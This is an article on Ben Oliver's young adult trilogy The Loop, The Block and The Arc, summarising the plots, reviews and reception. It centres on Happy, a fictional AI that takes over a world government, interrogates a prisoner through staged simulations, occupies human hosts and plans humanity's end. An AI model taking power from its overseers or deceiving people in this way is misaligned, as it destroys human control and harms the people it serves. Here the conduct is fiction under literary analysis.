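# Ben Oliver's The Block and Happy, the AI that runs its prisons

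## The Loop (2020): the world of the trilogy and its first prison

*The Block* is a young adult science fiction novel by the Scottish writer Ben Oliver, the second in a trilogy that begins with *The Loop* and ends with *The Arc*. The books follow Luka Kane, a teenager on death row in a future city, as he fights Happy, an artificial intelligence that runs the prisons and serves as the operating system of a world government. Happy first appears as a voice on the wall of Luka's cell and becomes the trilogy's villain.

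Oliver grew up in Scotland and studied English at the University of Stirling. According to Scholastic's *Books by Ben Oliver*, he finished *The Loop* in Edinburgh, where he taught English at a secondary school. He says in Olivia Jeggo's *An Interview with Ben Oliver* (2022) that *The Loop* was his first published novel. In The List's *Ben Oliver*, an interview from the first weeks of the Covid lockdown, he said that getting published had taken him about fifteen years and that he now could not go to a shop to buy a copy.

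*The Loop* came out in Britain on 2 April 2020, according to the publisher's page, Chicken House's *The Loop*. The American edition followed on 7 April, according to the US review magazine Kirkus Reviews (2020). *The Block* came out in Britain in 2021 and in the United States on 4 May of that year, according to Kirkus Reviews (2021) for the American date. *The Arc* came out in Britain on 7 April 2022, according to Hunts Bookshop, and in the United States on 16 August, according to Kirkus Reviews.

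### The Overseer, the Alts and the Regulars

According to YA Books Central's *The Loop (The Loop, #1)*, the novels take place after a Third World War that killed much of the population and left a single government. Galen Rye, a politician, leads it as Overseer. Kirkus Reviews likened him to Donald Trump or perhaps, given Oliver's nationality, Boris Johnson.

Readers disagree about how much Rye actually governs. Kirkus calls Happy the World Government's operating system. On Goodreads' *Loop 1. El circuito* page, one reviewer describes Happy as the government's adviser, while another writes that it controls everything, everywhere. A government can ignore an adviser, but it would have trouble ignoring the system that feeds its prisoners and locks their doors. Oliver's plot depends on a society that has stopped noticing this difference.

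Money divides everyone else into Alts (short for Altered), whose families could pay for genetically designed children and technological upgrades to the body, and Regulars, whose families could not. According to YA Books Central, this split decides where people live and what work and medical care they get. Luka is a Regular who lived in the Black Road Vertical, a kilometre-high tower block, before his arrest. Kirkus adds that he has dark skin, that the Alts are white, and that he and the inmates who escape with him all have some feature their society considers an imperfection. Alts can also end up on death row, including Tyco, the boy who is Luka's worst enemy in the prison.

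The Loop is the death row for people under eighteen, a circular, high-tech building in which every inmate lives alone. When the first book opens, Luka has spent 736 days there and will turn sixteen the next day, 2 June, so he arrived in late May two years earlier, just before he turned fourteen. Oliver holds back the reason for Luka's sentence. Nicholas Perez, another Goodreads reviewer, explains that Luka confessed to a crime he didn't commit to protect his sister.

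### One day in the Loop

Happy wakes the inmates and controls what they eat and when they sleep, according to What Book Next, a review site for young readers. The blurb of the Spanish edition, on Barnes & Noble's *Loop 1. El circuito* page, includes an announcement that could open such a day. It addresses Luka by his number, gives the date and the number of days he has been inside, and wishes him a happy birthday. The blurb doesn't name the speaker, but the announcement sounds like Happy.

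*Colleen Mondor Reviews The Loop by Ben Oliver*, in the science fiction magazine Locus, gives the fullest account of the hours that follow. Luka exercises in his cell, eats forgettable food and talks to the computer. For one hour he goes outside into a yard with walls so high that he can hear the other prisoners but not see them. Drones watch him throughout. Every day, Tyco uses the hour to shout that he will kill Luka if he gets the chance. Luka spends some of it talking through the wall with Kina, the girl in the next cell, and the two become close.

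The only human visitor of the day is the warden, Wren, a nineteen-year-old Alt who brings dinner and, against the rules, books. Luka gets through the rest of his time by reading. Tanja Jennings, in *The Loop by Ben Oliver*, a review for the site The Bookbag, quotes his comparison of books to "a cup of ice water in a desert". Wren is kind, but the prison keeps order through a detonator inside each inmate's heart, and the guards hold the trigger.

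The first chapter of Oliver's *The Loop* (2020) opens in the middle of an energy harvest, the process that draws power from the prisoners' bodies. A clear glass tube encloses Luka from floor to ceiling. He can't tell whether minutes or hours have passed, and the pain and panic make him hallucinate that he is back on the roof of the Black Road Vertical, where a blond boy pulls out a pistol and aims it at a girl in a witch mask. This is presumably part of the memory that explains his sentence. When the harvest stops, he is lying on the concrete with his heart pounding. Cold water full of chemicals drops from the ceiling and fills the tube until he is close to drowning. A grate opens, the water drains, and a blast of air almost hot enough to burn dries him before the tube lifts back into the ceiling. Luka calls the wash "a government-approved waterboarding" and the nearest thing the prisoners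 have to a shower.

Sources differ on what the stolen energy is for. According to Chicken House's *The Loop Reading Guide* (2022), it powers the prison. Mondor writes that it charges the city's batteries, and Kirkus links it to the upkeep of the Alts' bodies and way of life. A resting human body gives off only roughly a hundred watts, so the harvest would contribute little to any of these uses. It makes more sense as a punishment, which is how Publishers Weekly's *The Loop (The Loop #1)* (2020) describes it.

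The government makes it rain at midnight, half an hour after the harvest. Hundreds of small explosions go off across the sky, clouds spread from them and join, and rain falls like a monsoon for thirty minutes. Luka forces himself to stay awake for it every night. His cell is soundproof and his window is small, so he has to imagine the sound and smell from memory. The prison controls the rest of his day, but he chooses how to spend this half hour, which is why it matters so much later when the rain fails to come.

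### How Happy speaks

Between the harvest and the rain, Luka asks the wall to talk to him. A screen lights up and Happy answers in a female voice that he describes as "calm, almost comforting". The voice calls him "inmate" in the British text and uses his full number, Inmate 9-70-981, in the American edition (Oliver, 2020). When Luka says "Vitals", Happy reads out his heart rate (201 and falling), blood pressure (140 over 90), temperature (37.2 degrees) and breathing rate (41 breaths a minute). He then cuts it off and says thanks.

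Happy talks to Luka much as a phone assistant would. It waits for a command, carries it out and stops when he interrupts. It neither threatens him nor gloats, and on this evidence it has no personality. The figures it reports make the exchange horrifying. Luka has just come out of a machine that Happy's prison runs every night, and his pulse is 201, about three times a healthy resting rate. Happy measures his suffering precisely but treats the number as routine information and does nothing to help him.

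A minute later, as the rain begins, Luka whispers "Happy birthday" to himself. The screen says it back, with his number on the end, and he mutters his thanks. Happy is the only company he has at that hour. The scene works better if Happy means nothing by the greeting, though it can be read as mockery.

The chapter ends with his conclusion that this is what happens "when you let the machines decide the fate of humans". A Goodreads reviewer likewise writes that Happy can determine a person's fate without human help. Rich people still profit from what happens inside the prison, most clearly through the Delay.

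### Delays

Each prisoner faces an execution date every six months. The prisoner can postpone it by another six months by accepting a Delay, a medical or scientific experiment, but the death sentence stands. The experiments test surgery and technology that the Alts may later want for themselves. The reviewer for Belmont Public Library's *Book Review*, a member of its teen advisory board, says they exist to find out whether a new technology could improve the Alts. Many prisoners do not survive the experiments, which YA Books Central reports are performed without painkillers.

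At that rate, a child who entered the Loop at fourteen would need about eight Delays to reach eighteen. Inmates who grow too old for the Loop go to the Block, a prison with a worse reputation, where Luka expects to die.

According to Mondor, prisoners agree to the experiments because, with luck, they gain a little more time in a place that is horrible but perhaps bearable, while refusing means certain death on a known date. Under those terms, nobody has to force a prisoner into the operating theatre, which is useful to the people who run the experiments because each victim has consented. Luka sees through the arrangement. Lying in his cell after the rain, he reminds himself that he could refuse, accept the sentence and stop fighting. His need for the reminder suggests that he hardly feels he has a choice.

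The trilogy began with this bargain. Oliver told The List that he had the idea of a prisoner who gets a reduced sentence for taking part in an experiment for a good two years before he started writing, though he normally starts as soon as he gets an idea. The published version is crueller, because a reduced sentence eventually ends, while a Delay only postpones execution. He doesn't mention artificial intelligence when he describes the idea's origin. He mentions it when he sums up the finished book, as the thing that runs the prison, and it may well have come to him as part of the setting before it became the enemy.

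### The breakdown and the escape

The first signs of trouble are rumours of a war, which Luka hears over the yard walls. Nobody has fought a war since the world came under a single government, so the prisoners have little idea what to make of them. Then a Delay arrives off schedule. This is probably the mysterious treatment that, according to Publishers Weekly, kills some of the inmates and drives others mad.

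After that the routine fails piece by piece. Luka's screen goes black, no food comes, and one night the rain does not fall. According to School Library Journal's *The Loop*, the guards disappear and a new rumour spreads of a virus outside that turns ordinary people into killers. Kirkus attributes the failures inside the prison to an unexplained shutdown of Happy. Happy has controlled every hour of Luka's life for two years, so the shutdown gives him his first chance to leave, but it also leaves him with no one to feed him.

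In Chicken House's synopsis, Wren tells Luka to get out, warning that a breakout may be his only chance to save himself and the world. Soon afterwards she loses her mind and becomes a Smiler, the prisoners' name for people who have turned murderous. A door then severs her arm, an accident that the Belmont reviewer drily notes helped Luka's group escape.

Outside, they travel through train tunnels full of starving rats, which eat a young girl alive. They meet soldiers with weapons far more powerful than ordinary guns. Tyco is also free and still hunting Luka. In the city, people are slaughtering one another. Reviews differ on who has turned violent. The Belmont review says the Alts, while Publishers Weekly and YA Books Central describe the population at large. Above all, Luka wants to find his family.

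Luka discovers that Happy is behind the catastrophe. The AI has taken over the government it was supposed to serve and has begun to take over people. The trilogy uses the word "host" for a human whose brain Happy has occupied. Happy, once a voice from the cell wall, now has human bodies. Perez calls the hosts Happy's "physical avatars" and reports that they describe humanity as a disease. On the first page of Oliver's *The Block* (2021), Luka remembers a friend, Pander, who killed herself after Happy "uploaded itself into her", but the novel soon gives readers reason to doubt the scene in which he remembers this.

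Happy's plan against humanity has three phases, and two have begun by the time Luka understands what he is facing. Reviews of the first book describe the damage but don't sort it into phases. One of the two is probably the phase in which ordinary people become killers, but the other is harder to identify. Oliver may not have had the whole plan worked out himself. He told The List that he does not plan his books, and that he had wanted a trilogy without knowing what the second and third volumes would be about.

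According to Perez, Luka discovers at the end of *The Loop* that he is a prisoner in the Block and that the events readers have followed since he escaped the Loop are his memories. His friends break in to free him, but he cannot tell whether the rescue is real.

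## The Block (2021): a prison with a simulation for questioning

*The Block*, which Chicken House published in Britain on 1 April 2021, opens six days after Luka's side wins a war. Luka is lying in his old home on the 177th floor of the Black Road Vertical, going over how his friends died. In the first chapter's account, an Alt loyal to Happy stabbed Pod, and Malachai died in a battle on City Level Two. Igby died flying to fetch a keycard for the bunker that held Happy's servers. Akimi ran into the power storage facility with plasma grenades and blew up herself and Happy's energy supply. After that, the survivors only had to stay alive until the AI's reserves ran out.

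Kina comes in, lies down beside Luka and asks what he is thinking about. They talk about the guilt of surviving, and she tells him that people will remember the dead as heroes. The chapter is barely two pages long and ends with Luka thinking, "When is it going to happen?"

The novel soon reveals that this scene is another simulation, which Happy has built to find out where Luka's friends are hiding, according to the Goodreads reviewer For The Novel Lovers, who retells the whole book. Luka is still in the Block. Perez places the story more than a month after the end of *The Loop*, so the rescue that closed that book either failed or, more likely, never took place.

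On a second reading, Kina's question is the important line. If the war is over and nearly everyone is dead, Luka has no secret left to protect, and a girl he loves is inviting him to talk. He answers only, "Just . . . everything". His last thought suggests that he already has doubts and is waiting for the scene to break or for the real question to come. Happy is willing to stage its own defeat to get an answer. Readers can't rely on the chapter for Happy's weak points, since Happy made up the story of how it lost.

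### A day in the Block

According to Scholastic, the energy harvest in the Block lasts twelve hours a day. Luka is then completely immobilised, whereas in the Loop he had an hour in the yard, books, and a friend on the other side of a wall.

Kirkus calls prisoners like Luka batteries, but even a twelve-hour harvest would yield only about as much energy as an electric oven uses in half an hour, and the Block holds few prisoners. Luka learns that Kina, Wren, Woods and Malachai are there with him and that everyone else has died, though he doesn't know why. Happy evidently has uses for these five besides energy.

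The prisoners' only relief is the Sane Zone, a simulation that keeps them sane while their bodies lie still. Yujay A. (2022), a tenth-grader who reviewed *The Block* for the Emma Clark library's teen site, says it shows prisoners scenes from their own past or a life outside. Scholastic describes the second sort as fantasies that the prisoners live out. In the novel's epigraph, from Margaret Atwood's *The Year of the Flood*, a character wonders why the world looks so beautiful to people who are about to die, and whether this is mercy. It is similarly unclear whether the Sane Zone is merciful, since it also keeps prisoners fit for another twelve hours in the harvest. Happy takes over human brains as well, so it presumably prefers to keep them working.

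Happy uses the simulation to question Luka. It puts him in a scene where he seems to be free and surrounds him with people he trusts. The scene takes away his reasons for keeping quiet, as the false victory does, and Happy waits for him to let his friends' location slip. The method works only if Luka reveals the answer himself, which shows that Happy can't simply read it in his memory. Luka also works out that his friends must be alive and free, because Happy keeps asking where they are.

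Accounts differ on when Happy starts using the Sane Zone to question Luka. Yujay A. describes it as an interrogation from the start. According to For The Novel Lovers, Luka takes comfort in it at first, until Happy turns it into another torment after other methods fail. He nearly gives in several times. If the second account is right, Happy is taking a risk, because the Sane Zone kept Luka sane, and he can't tell Happy anything useful if he goes mad.

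### A failed escape and a real one

Luka spends his time in the Block winning over a guard, whom Yujay A. describes as naive and sorry for him. In Luka's first escape attempt, the guard lets him out of his cell and he tries to leave with Kina, but a group of Alts under Happy's control stops them.

The only weakness Luka finds in the Block is that a human guard can pity a prisoner, and he finds nothing similar to exploit in Happy's Alts. Replacing the remaining human staff with hosts would remove that weakness, and Happy is making more hosts all the time.

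Luka goes back to the same routine for weeks and comes close to losing his mind. Then Pander and others from the group break into the prison. After so many staged scenes, Luka assumes this is another one.

It is hard to say what should convince Luka that his rescue is real. Nothing he sees or hears can prove it, because Happy can simulate sights and sounds. Even the running joke he shares with Kina, which the Goodreads reviewer Kaitlyn B. mentions, may not be proof, because they got to know each other in a yard full of drones and Happy may have heard everything they said there. A better test would use the one thing Happy lacks, the location of the hiding place. If Luka knows where it is and his rescuers take him there without asking him the way, then either they are his friends or Happy has already found it, and in both cases his silence no longer protects anyone.

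He would get that result only at the end of the journey, but he has to decide in his cell. He can safely go with them without knowing whether the rescue is real, as long as he says nothing about the location. If it is real, he gets out, and if it is a simulation, Happy learns nothing new.

Yujay A. writes that Luka's friends convince him he is not in a simulation, while For The Novel Lovers credits Kina, who keeps him sane as his mind slips. A friend's reassurance is weak proof, since Happy has already shown Luka a false Kina. But after weeks of being unable to move, he is probably in no state to weigh evidence, and it is believable that he would follow someone he trusts.

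Luka narrates, so readers know only what he knows, and Kirkus notes that they are soon questioning reality along with him. They have already believed in one victory that never happened. Everything from the rescue onwards is real, though, including the friends taking him to their base.

### Hiding from Happy

The escape comes about a quarter of the way into the book. Woods and Malachai miss it because Happy had them moved a few days earlier, and nobody knows where. Wren gets out, but in a worse state than the others because she lacks the enhancements that helped them through the Block.

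The group flees through old subway tunnels. Wren wears a hat to cover the panoptic camera implanted in her forehead. When she takes the hat off, Happy can see where they are and sends a train at them. They only just get out of the way.

Their base is a library, chosen partly because its design lets them watch for drones. Pod and Igby, the group's engineers, have built a scrambler to hide it and a panic room underneath. When Luka, Kina and Wren arrive, someone knocks them out, and they wake to find that a Dr Ortega has operated on them. She has taken out Luka's camera and the cuffs inside his wrists. Yujay A. calls her a mad scientist. Luka is sure he has met her before but can't place her.

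No one can tell him how they have stayed hidden until after the operation. Along with the scrambler, they rely on technology from the 21st century, probably because Happy runs everything modern in the city but gets no information from old machines that aren't connected to it. This limits what the group can do, because whenever they need a newer part, they have to find it in streets that Happy is filling with soldiers.

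One of their hiding devices, Apple-Moth, is a small flying drone that can talk. It was once a children's toy and now works as a scrambler. Chicken House calls it "annoyingly cheerful". Kirkus says it supplies light humour and "offers another side of AI technology", but doesn't expand on the second remark. Happy controls a city, and Luka can't reach anything behind its calm voice. Apple-Moth is an obsolete toy, but it has a personality and helps the people it is with. Oliver therefore seems less worried about machines that think than about how much people have let one of them run. Apple-Moth never has Happy's power, though, so the book doesn't show what it would do with it. The Goodreads reviewer Liv Chalmers reports that Apple-Moth dies before the end of the book.

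### Woods and Malachai

Igby needs a processor to trace the two missing friends. The group draws lots to decide who will look for one, and the task goes to Luka, Akimi and Samira (Sam), a heavily pregnant newcomer. Akimi looks for supplies while Luka and Sam search a burnt-out house, where a Smiler attacks Sam. Then drones and soldiers arrive. Luka and Sam hide in an old bar, where he gets drunk, which hinders them when they get a chance to leave. Sam kills several soldiers, and she and Luka walk home in the soldiers' uniforms.

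Igby uses the processor to find that Woods and Malachai are in the Arc, Happy's headquarters, and that Happy will upload itself into both of them that day. Luka's stolen uniform carries a rank high enough to get him through the door, so he volunteers. The others don't expect to see him again. Before Luka leaves, Ortega asks him to destroy something inside.

The thing is probably a machine that Perez describes, which performs the surgery that turns people into hosts and holds the last surviving record of how to make a healing nanotechnology. Luka destroys the machine. Perez reasonably wonders why Happy, an AI, never made a backup.

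Apple-Moth gets Luka into the building, but Luka arrives only seconds before the upload finishes, too late to save Woods. Woods has just enough time to kill himself. Luka has already seen Pander do the same after Happy entered her, in the simulation's false memory on the first page.

Luka reaches Malachai in time and stops the upload by removing his friend's mechanical eyes, which suggests that Happy was entering through them. Tyco, Luka's old enemy from the Loop, whom he had believed dead, is lying beside them. Soldiers corner Luka and Malachai on the way out, but Luka's sister Molly, whose crime he confessed to, arrives with a band of the Missing and saves them.

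### The Missing and Purgatory

According to Scholastic's description, Luka must build an army, and the hundreds of people known as the Missing are the only ones left to recruit. They hide from Happy through a procedure called Safe-Death. Molly takes Luka and Malachai to a place called Purgatory and kills them using this procedure, which Luka had heard of only in stories. The body shows no life for Happy to detect, while the mind goes on in a virtual hotel. This works better than any scrambler, but the Missing can't fight while they are clinically dead.

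Before she does it, Molly warns her brother that something is wrong inside and that he should leave as soon as he can. He and Malachai grow dizzy, then forget the warning, and days pass that they cannot count. The hotel's artificial staff are mostly mute and move like zombies, but one of them, the receptionist, reminds Luka that he has to go. Sueda, another Goodreads reviewer, doubts that a character who can barely manage his own lines could say this, and suspects that the warnings come from Luka's own mind.

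They try to leave but can't until Malachai kicks Dr Etcetera Price, the scientist who set up the place and runs it, across the room. Back in their bodies, they discover that Price has been drugging everyone in Purgatory to keep them happy. Price comes out after them and shoots Luka to protect what he has built, but Molly stops him from doing more.

In *The Block*, Price, a human, forces people who came to him for safety to feel content. A reader might expect this of Happy, given the villain's name. Perez disagrees with Price's methods but understands them. Price's guests are more or less alive, and Happy hasn't found them. Among Luka's friends, Kina would also rather keep running until they find somewhere peaceful, while Igby and Pander want to fight.

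In the Block, Luka suspected everything, and his suspicion kept his friends alive. The drugs in Purgatory take that suspicion away, so he stays in a false world because he no longer thinks to question it. When Happy's drones approach, Pod switches off the drugging mechanism and the group goes back in with clear heads. They then learn what Happy intends for humanity and why hiding in Purgatory will not save anyone from it.

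### The flooded room

Luka sets off to fetch the friends still at the library. On the way he realises what Happy means to do with the mass of drones he saw in the Arc. When he gets back, Sam is in labour and the building is surrounded. Mosquito drones throw themselves at the windows and Alts force their way in. In the middle of the fight, Tyco shoots Akimi with a weapon called a Deleter, and the death changes nothing. Sueda found it oddly random, but it is more effective after the first chapter, where the simulated Akimi gets a hero's death that wins the war.

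The others reach the panic room, which starts to fill with water. Someone has to stay behind and hold the door so the rest can get out. Luka offers to come quietly and serve as a battery if Happy and Tyco let his friends go. Tyco isn't allowed to kill Luka, so he demands that one of the others die in Luka's place, knowing that whoever holds the door will die.

Igby agrees to stay, but Pod, who loves him, punches him unconscious and takes his place. When Igby wakes, Pod is already shut in the flooding room, and they finally tell each other how they feel over a radio. Igby keeps calling after Pod stops answering. Sam, who has given birth in the meantime, walks out with the rest.

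Luka makes sure nobody is following him and goes to meet Tyco. Happy gains almost nothing from one more human battery, but in the Arc it becomes clearer why Luka is worth bargaining for. His captors want him to retract a statement, and he uses the occasion to encourage the rebellion instead. Sueda recalls him arguing that no promise of peace or a better future can justify genocide, and that the rich enjoy the sight of their superiority as much as the wealth they take from the poor.

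They then kill Luka. Readers might suspect another simulation after the opening of *The Block*, but Chicken House's description of *The Arc* presents the execution as real, even though a lab assistant later finds Luka alive in a locked laboratory.

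## The Arc (2022) and what Happy wants

*The Arc* opens on the night of the execution with a new narrator, Chester "Chilly" Beckett. He is an Alt, a lab assistant and the youngest member of the government's science team, according to Kirkus Reviews (2022). In the extract on Chicken House's page for the novel, he has been repeating a few lines of an old song about taking any port in a storm ever since "they killed that boy on the stage". He admits that the song isn't stuck in his head and that he is making himself repeat it. He does the same with his opinion of Luka: "he was a bad person. He was a bad person."

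According to Scholastic's *The Arc (The Third Book of The Loop Trilogy)*, the crowd of Alts cheered as Luka died, although they had heard the truth about their leaders. Chester didn't cheer. Still uneasy, he sets out to learn what happens in a locked laboratory on the 65th floor, where he finds three paralysed people, including Luka.

Luka's captors are torturing all three to extract a formula for regeneration. YA Books Central's *The Arc (The Third Book of The Loop Trilogy)* mentions that Luka heals almost instantly, which presumably explains how he survived. It also explains why his captors keep him. In *The Block* he destroyed the machine holding the last record of the healing nanotechnology, so they now have to look for it in living bodies.

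Chester also discovers that Happy will end humanity in nine days, and the chapter headings become a countdown. Scholastic describes the weapon as "planet-eating nano-bots", presumably the third phase of the plan. Chester gets Luka and the others out, and they find Kina and the rest of the group. He then goes into Purgatory, the virtual hotel from the second book, and Luka takes over most of the narration. Tyco turns up repeatedly, and the Goodreads reviewer Liv Chalmers hoped at one point that he would be redeemed, but Malachai eventually kills him.

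### How Happy ends

Happy has stored up human empathy over the years, and the group plans to release all of it into Happy's own system. Breana Gardener, whose Goodreads review gives the fullest account of the ending, doesn't explain how a machine stores empathy or why Happy kept it.

They go back to the Loop to do it. Whoever enters the system will almost certainly die, so Igby locks up his friends and goes in alone. When Luka learns that Igby is struggling, he gets out and follows him. Happy puts him through simulations of his fears. Its mind is full of symbols, which Igby points out as they go. Near the end Igby stops to buy Luka time, and dies. Luka releases the empathy. Happy can now feel what it has done to people and is appalled. It undoes most of the damage and destroys itself, and Luka dies with it.

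For this to work, Happy must have lacked feeling rather than facts. The reading of Luka's vitals in the first chapter of *The Loop* fits that well. At the end of that chapter, Luka complains about machines and about what happens "when you take compassion out of leadership", in a passage the Goodreads reviewer farahxreads quotes at greater length. Two books later, in *The Arc*, he restores some of that compassion.

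Readers disagree about whether Happy feels anything before that. YA Books Central describes it as sentient but without empathy. Sueda thinks it begins to develop emotions as Luka keeps escaping, and reports that it grows desperate when he is about to open the last door. Both could be right, since a machine could fear for its own plans and still feel nothing for anyone else.

The weak point is how quickly Happy changes. Charley, another Goodreads reviewer, complains that Happy and Luka never have a conversation, and that the AI becomes good and deletes itself within seconds. An argument with Luka would have made a dramatic scene, and it would also have forced Happy to defend its reasons just when it could finally see what was wrong with them.

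In an epilogue set a year later, the friends have gone their separate ways, and Chester supports a plan to erase history so that nobody repeats it. The Goodreads reviewer Atlee quotes him: "Kill the past so the future can be better." Charley objects that this sounds like the censorship and manipulation the characters have spent three books fighting. Chester's reasoning also resembles the argument Luka rejected before his execution, that a better future can excuse a terrible act, although Chester wants to erase only history. Oliver may well intend the plan to make readers uncomfortable. Joanne, who disliked the ending, concluded that people still hadn't learnt anything and called this probably the most realistic part of the book.

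### Who is safe in the Arc

The Arc is Happy's headquarters and houses the government's scientists. Kirkus Reviews calls it protective, and its name sounds like Noah's ark. Chester's song about a port in a storm also suits it. He describes the song as one of the last to chart "before the world ended", as if he had already survived the catastrophe and were now safe.

A member of the science team doesn't know that Happy means to end humanity until he discovers it, which suggests that many of the Alts around him don't know. They probably expect the Arc to protect them from whatever happens outside.

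YA Books Central blames their attitude on Happy, which has made the remaining people so complacent that they take the truth for a lie. Chester's first page suggests that they also partly deceive themselves. Nobody orders him to sing. He saw a boy die, and part of him thinks it was wrong, but he is working hard not to think about it. The Alts also have a lot to lose by believing Luka, because anyone who accepts that he told the truth has to think about where their own upgrades came from.

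Hosts have no choice about serving Happy, though Alt soldiers may, and Tyco has his own reasons for wanting Luka dead. On the Goodreads page for *The Block (The Loop series book 2)*, Nicholas Perez wonders whether the rebels would do better to accept Happy's terms, which he describes as becoming an Alt soldier or a host. Under those terms, some human bodies would survive. Yujay A. likewise says the plan is to "control or kill all humans", while accounts of the last book mention only killing.

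The regeneration formula complicates this, because nobody needs to heal if everyone will be dead in nine days. Perhaps the scientists want it because they expect to outlive the rest of humanity, or perhaps Happy wants it so that its hosts will last. The second explanation fits the machine Luka destroyed, which also turned people into hosts. In that case, "the end of humanity" might mean the end of human minds, with Happy keeping some of the bodies. But a swarm that eats the planet would be an odd way to do that, and the question remains open.

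### Why Happy wants humanity gone

Happy's hosts justify themselves in *The Loop* by calling humanity a disease. In his Goodreads review of the book, Perez finds this unoriginal and compares it to Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer has wiped out nearly everyone and tortures the few people left. Unlike Ellison's computer, which hates humans, Happy's hosts sound more like doctors giving a diagnosis.

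It isn't obvious what the disease is harming, though. The natural candidate is the Earth, where humans have fought a third world war, and a machine that counted the dead could make a case against them. The phrase "planet-eating" counts against this reading, but it may be a publisher's exaggeration, since there is still an Earth to repair when Happy repents. If it is accurate, Happy can't be acting for the planet's sake, and the talk of disease is either an excuse or a judgement that nobody has thought through.

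In his last speech in *The Block*, Luka rejects genocide as a way to a better future, which suggests that someone has also offered him a more hopeful argument for it. He would refuse even if Happy were right about humanity's wars and cruelty. This is probably the strongest argument anyone makes against Happy in the trilogy, but Happy eventually loses because it starts to feel.

Reviewers don't say who built Happy. Erin, who reviewed *The Loop*, remembers a brief mention of the war, after which "the machines took over for some reason". Belmont Public Library's reviewer has Happy "overseeing decisions", which sounds like a job that people gave it. Perhaps the new world government adopted Happy to help it keep the peace, but the reviews don't confirm this. The disease speech is compatible with two kinds of failure, and Happy's original instructions would show which one this is. People may have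 told Happy to prevent war by any means, and it took the order too far by deciding to remove everyone who could start one. Or they may have built it to run prisons and heating systems, and it came up with extermination by itself.

### Did Happy escape, or did someone let it out?

In Yujay A.'s account, Happy takes over the government and then people's brains. The publisher's description of *The Block* on Goodreads instead puts a human, the Overseer Galen Rye, in charge of the threat, and ends by warning that only an army can stop "Galen from carrying out his plans". Perez also reports that Rye and Happy both mention that the healing record no longer exists anywhere else, as if they were working on the same project. According to Chalmers, Luka remembers in *The Arc* that Rye told him nobody before Luka had escaped the Loop or the Block.

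It isn't clear from the reviews what role Rye plays. He could be a willing partner who expects a place among the survivors, a politician who thinks he is still giving the orders, or a host, in which case "Galen's plans" are Happy's.

The prisons, the Delays and the division between Alts and Regulars were all in place before the takeover, while Happy was still supposed to be serving the government. It isn't certain whose idea the energy harvest was. Kirkus Reviews says the government did the harvesting, while the Goodreads reviewer Insert Name Here writes that Happy found the way to extract the energy. Either way, officials let it continue and rich families lived off the results. They had given Happy years of practice in treating some people as supplies. Its later plan extends that treatment to everyone, including the Alts who thought they were exempt.

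### Does Happy force people to be well?

With its name, soothing voice and virtual world, Happy looks like a familiar kind of villain, the machine that makes everyone content whether they like it or not. Some details support this reading. Happy wishes Luka a happy birthday in his cell. Two Goodreads reviewers of *The Loop* quote the line "Everything is as it should be", which would suit such a regime, and by the last book the surviving Alts are complacent enough to believe it.

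Happy never gives up another goal to make a person feel better, which suggests that it doesn't value human contentment for its own sake. In the Block, the Sane Zone comforts prisoners only as far as the harvest and the interrogation require. Complacent Alts are also useful to Happy because they don't rebel. A ruler that cared about human contentment, even in a horrible way, would need to keep some humans alive.

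It seems unlikely that Happy wants to kill everyone out of a twisted kindness, as a way to end all suffering. A machine with that motive would have no reason to torture three people on the 65th floor in the meantime. Happy's hosts also talk about humans as the disease, which suggests that human suffering isn't their concern. The ending counts against this reading as well. If Happy had been acting out of misplaced care, a flood of empathy should have strengthened that motive, but Happy is horrified instead.

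Happy's name suggests a villain like the robots in Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, a science fiction novel from the late 1940s. They follow a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they forbid anything risky. They watch every human action, and they alter the minds of people who resist until those people are happy. In the Loop, Williamson's robots would confiscate the detonators, stop the experiments and never let Luka near a high roof again, but they would also alter his mind if he resisted. The closest match for them in Oliver's trilogy is a human, Dr Price, who runs Purgatory.

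Happy has more in common with the prison in Catherine Fisher's young adult novel *Incarceron* (2007). The building is an artificial intelligence that watches its inmates through glowing red cameras and punishes or kills them without mercy. Fisher explains how it became this way, which Oliver's reviewers don't do for Happy. A group of scholars, the Sapienti, built Incarceron to hold the world's criminals and reform them into a perfect society, with education and health care for all. Then they sealed it, and over the years the people inside corrupted the machine. Happy's case differs because, as far as anyone reports, the Loop was never meant to help its prisoners.

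The two books also differ in why outsiders don't intervene. In Incarceron, the Warden is one of the few people who know what the prison has become, and he has to tell everyone outside that the experiment is a success because the truth might make them act. Luka tells the Alts in the Arc the truth in person, and nearly all of them cheer when he dies for it.

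## How the books were received

*The Block* got little attention from professional critics, but its one major review was very favorable. Kirkus Reviews wrote that some second novels "dip or stall" but that this one does its job, filling in the background of the series while building to a cliffhanger. The print version of the review also carries a star, which Kirkus gives to books of exceptional merit.

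Yujay A., a tenth-grader, gave *The Block* five stars and found it fast enough to stay interesting but still easy to follow, recommending it for eighth grade and up because of the violence and strong language. On the reading site The StoryGraph, aiden_pkb also gave it five stars, loved the friendly drone Apple-Moth immediately and called the book "heavily underrated".

Reviewers may have overlooked *The Block*. The American publisher's page, Scholastic's *The Block (The Second Book of The Loop Trilogy)*, carries six endorsements, all for the first book, *The Loop*. Two come from School Library Journal and one from Booklist, the American Library Association's review magazine. The British publisher's blurb, as shown on the children's book review site Toppsta, also quotes the Observer and Entertainment Weekly on the first book. Publishers usually quote a good review when they have one, so these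 outlets probably either skipped *The Block* or had nothing flattering to say about it. This inference isn't certain, since Scholastic also leaves out the starred Kirkus review.

### The first book and the last

Critics gave *The Loop* a much bigger welcome. Kirkus Reviews called it "a script-ready story with blockbuster potential". Publishers Weekly found it harrowing, admired its portrayal of a surveillance state, and thought its emphasis on human connection made it stronger. In the lines that publishers and agents chose to quote, The Observer, School Library Journal and Booklist all compared it to James Dashner's *The Maze Runner*, another novel about imprisoned teenagers. The Bookseller did too, according to the literary agency Madeleine Milburn's *The Loop publishes today with Chicken House*.

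Booklist also compared the first book to *The Matrix*, the film in which machines draw power from human bodies and keep people's minds busy in a simulation. The comparison was perceptive, and it fits the second book even better.

The sharpest disagreement was between Locus and The Bookbag. In Locus, Mondor called the action first rate and the technology well explained, and thought Oliver took care even with characters who last only a few pages. She recommended the book to readers who like bleak futures. For The Bookbag, Jennings gave it 3.5 out of 5 and complained that it had too many ingredients, finding traces of *1984*, Alcatraz, James Herbert's mutant rats and the zombie film *28 Days Later*. Jennings also objected to continuity errors, clichéd plot devices and out-of-place swearing, but still advised people to buy the book.

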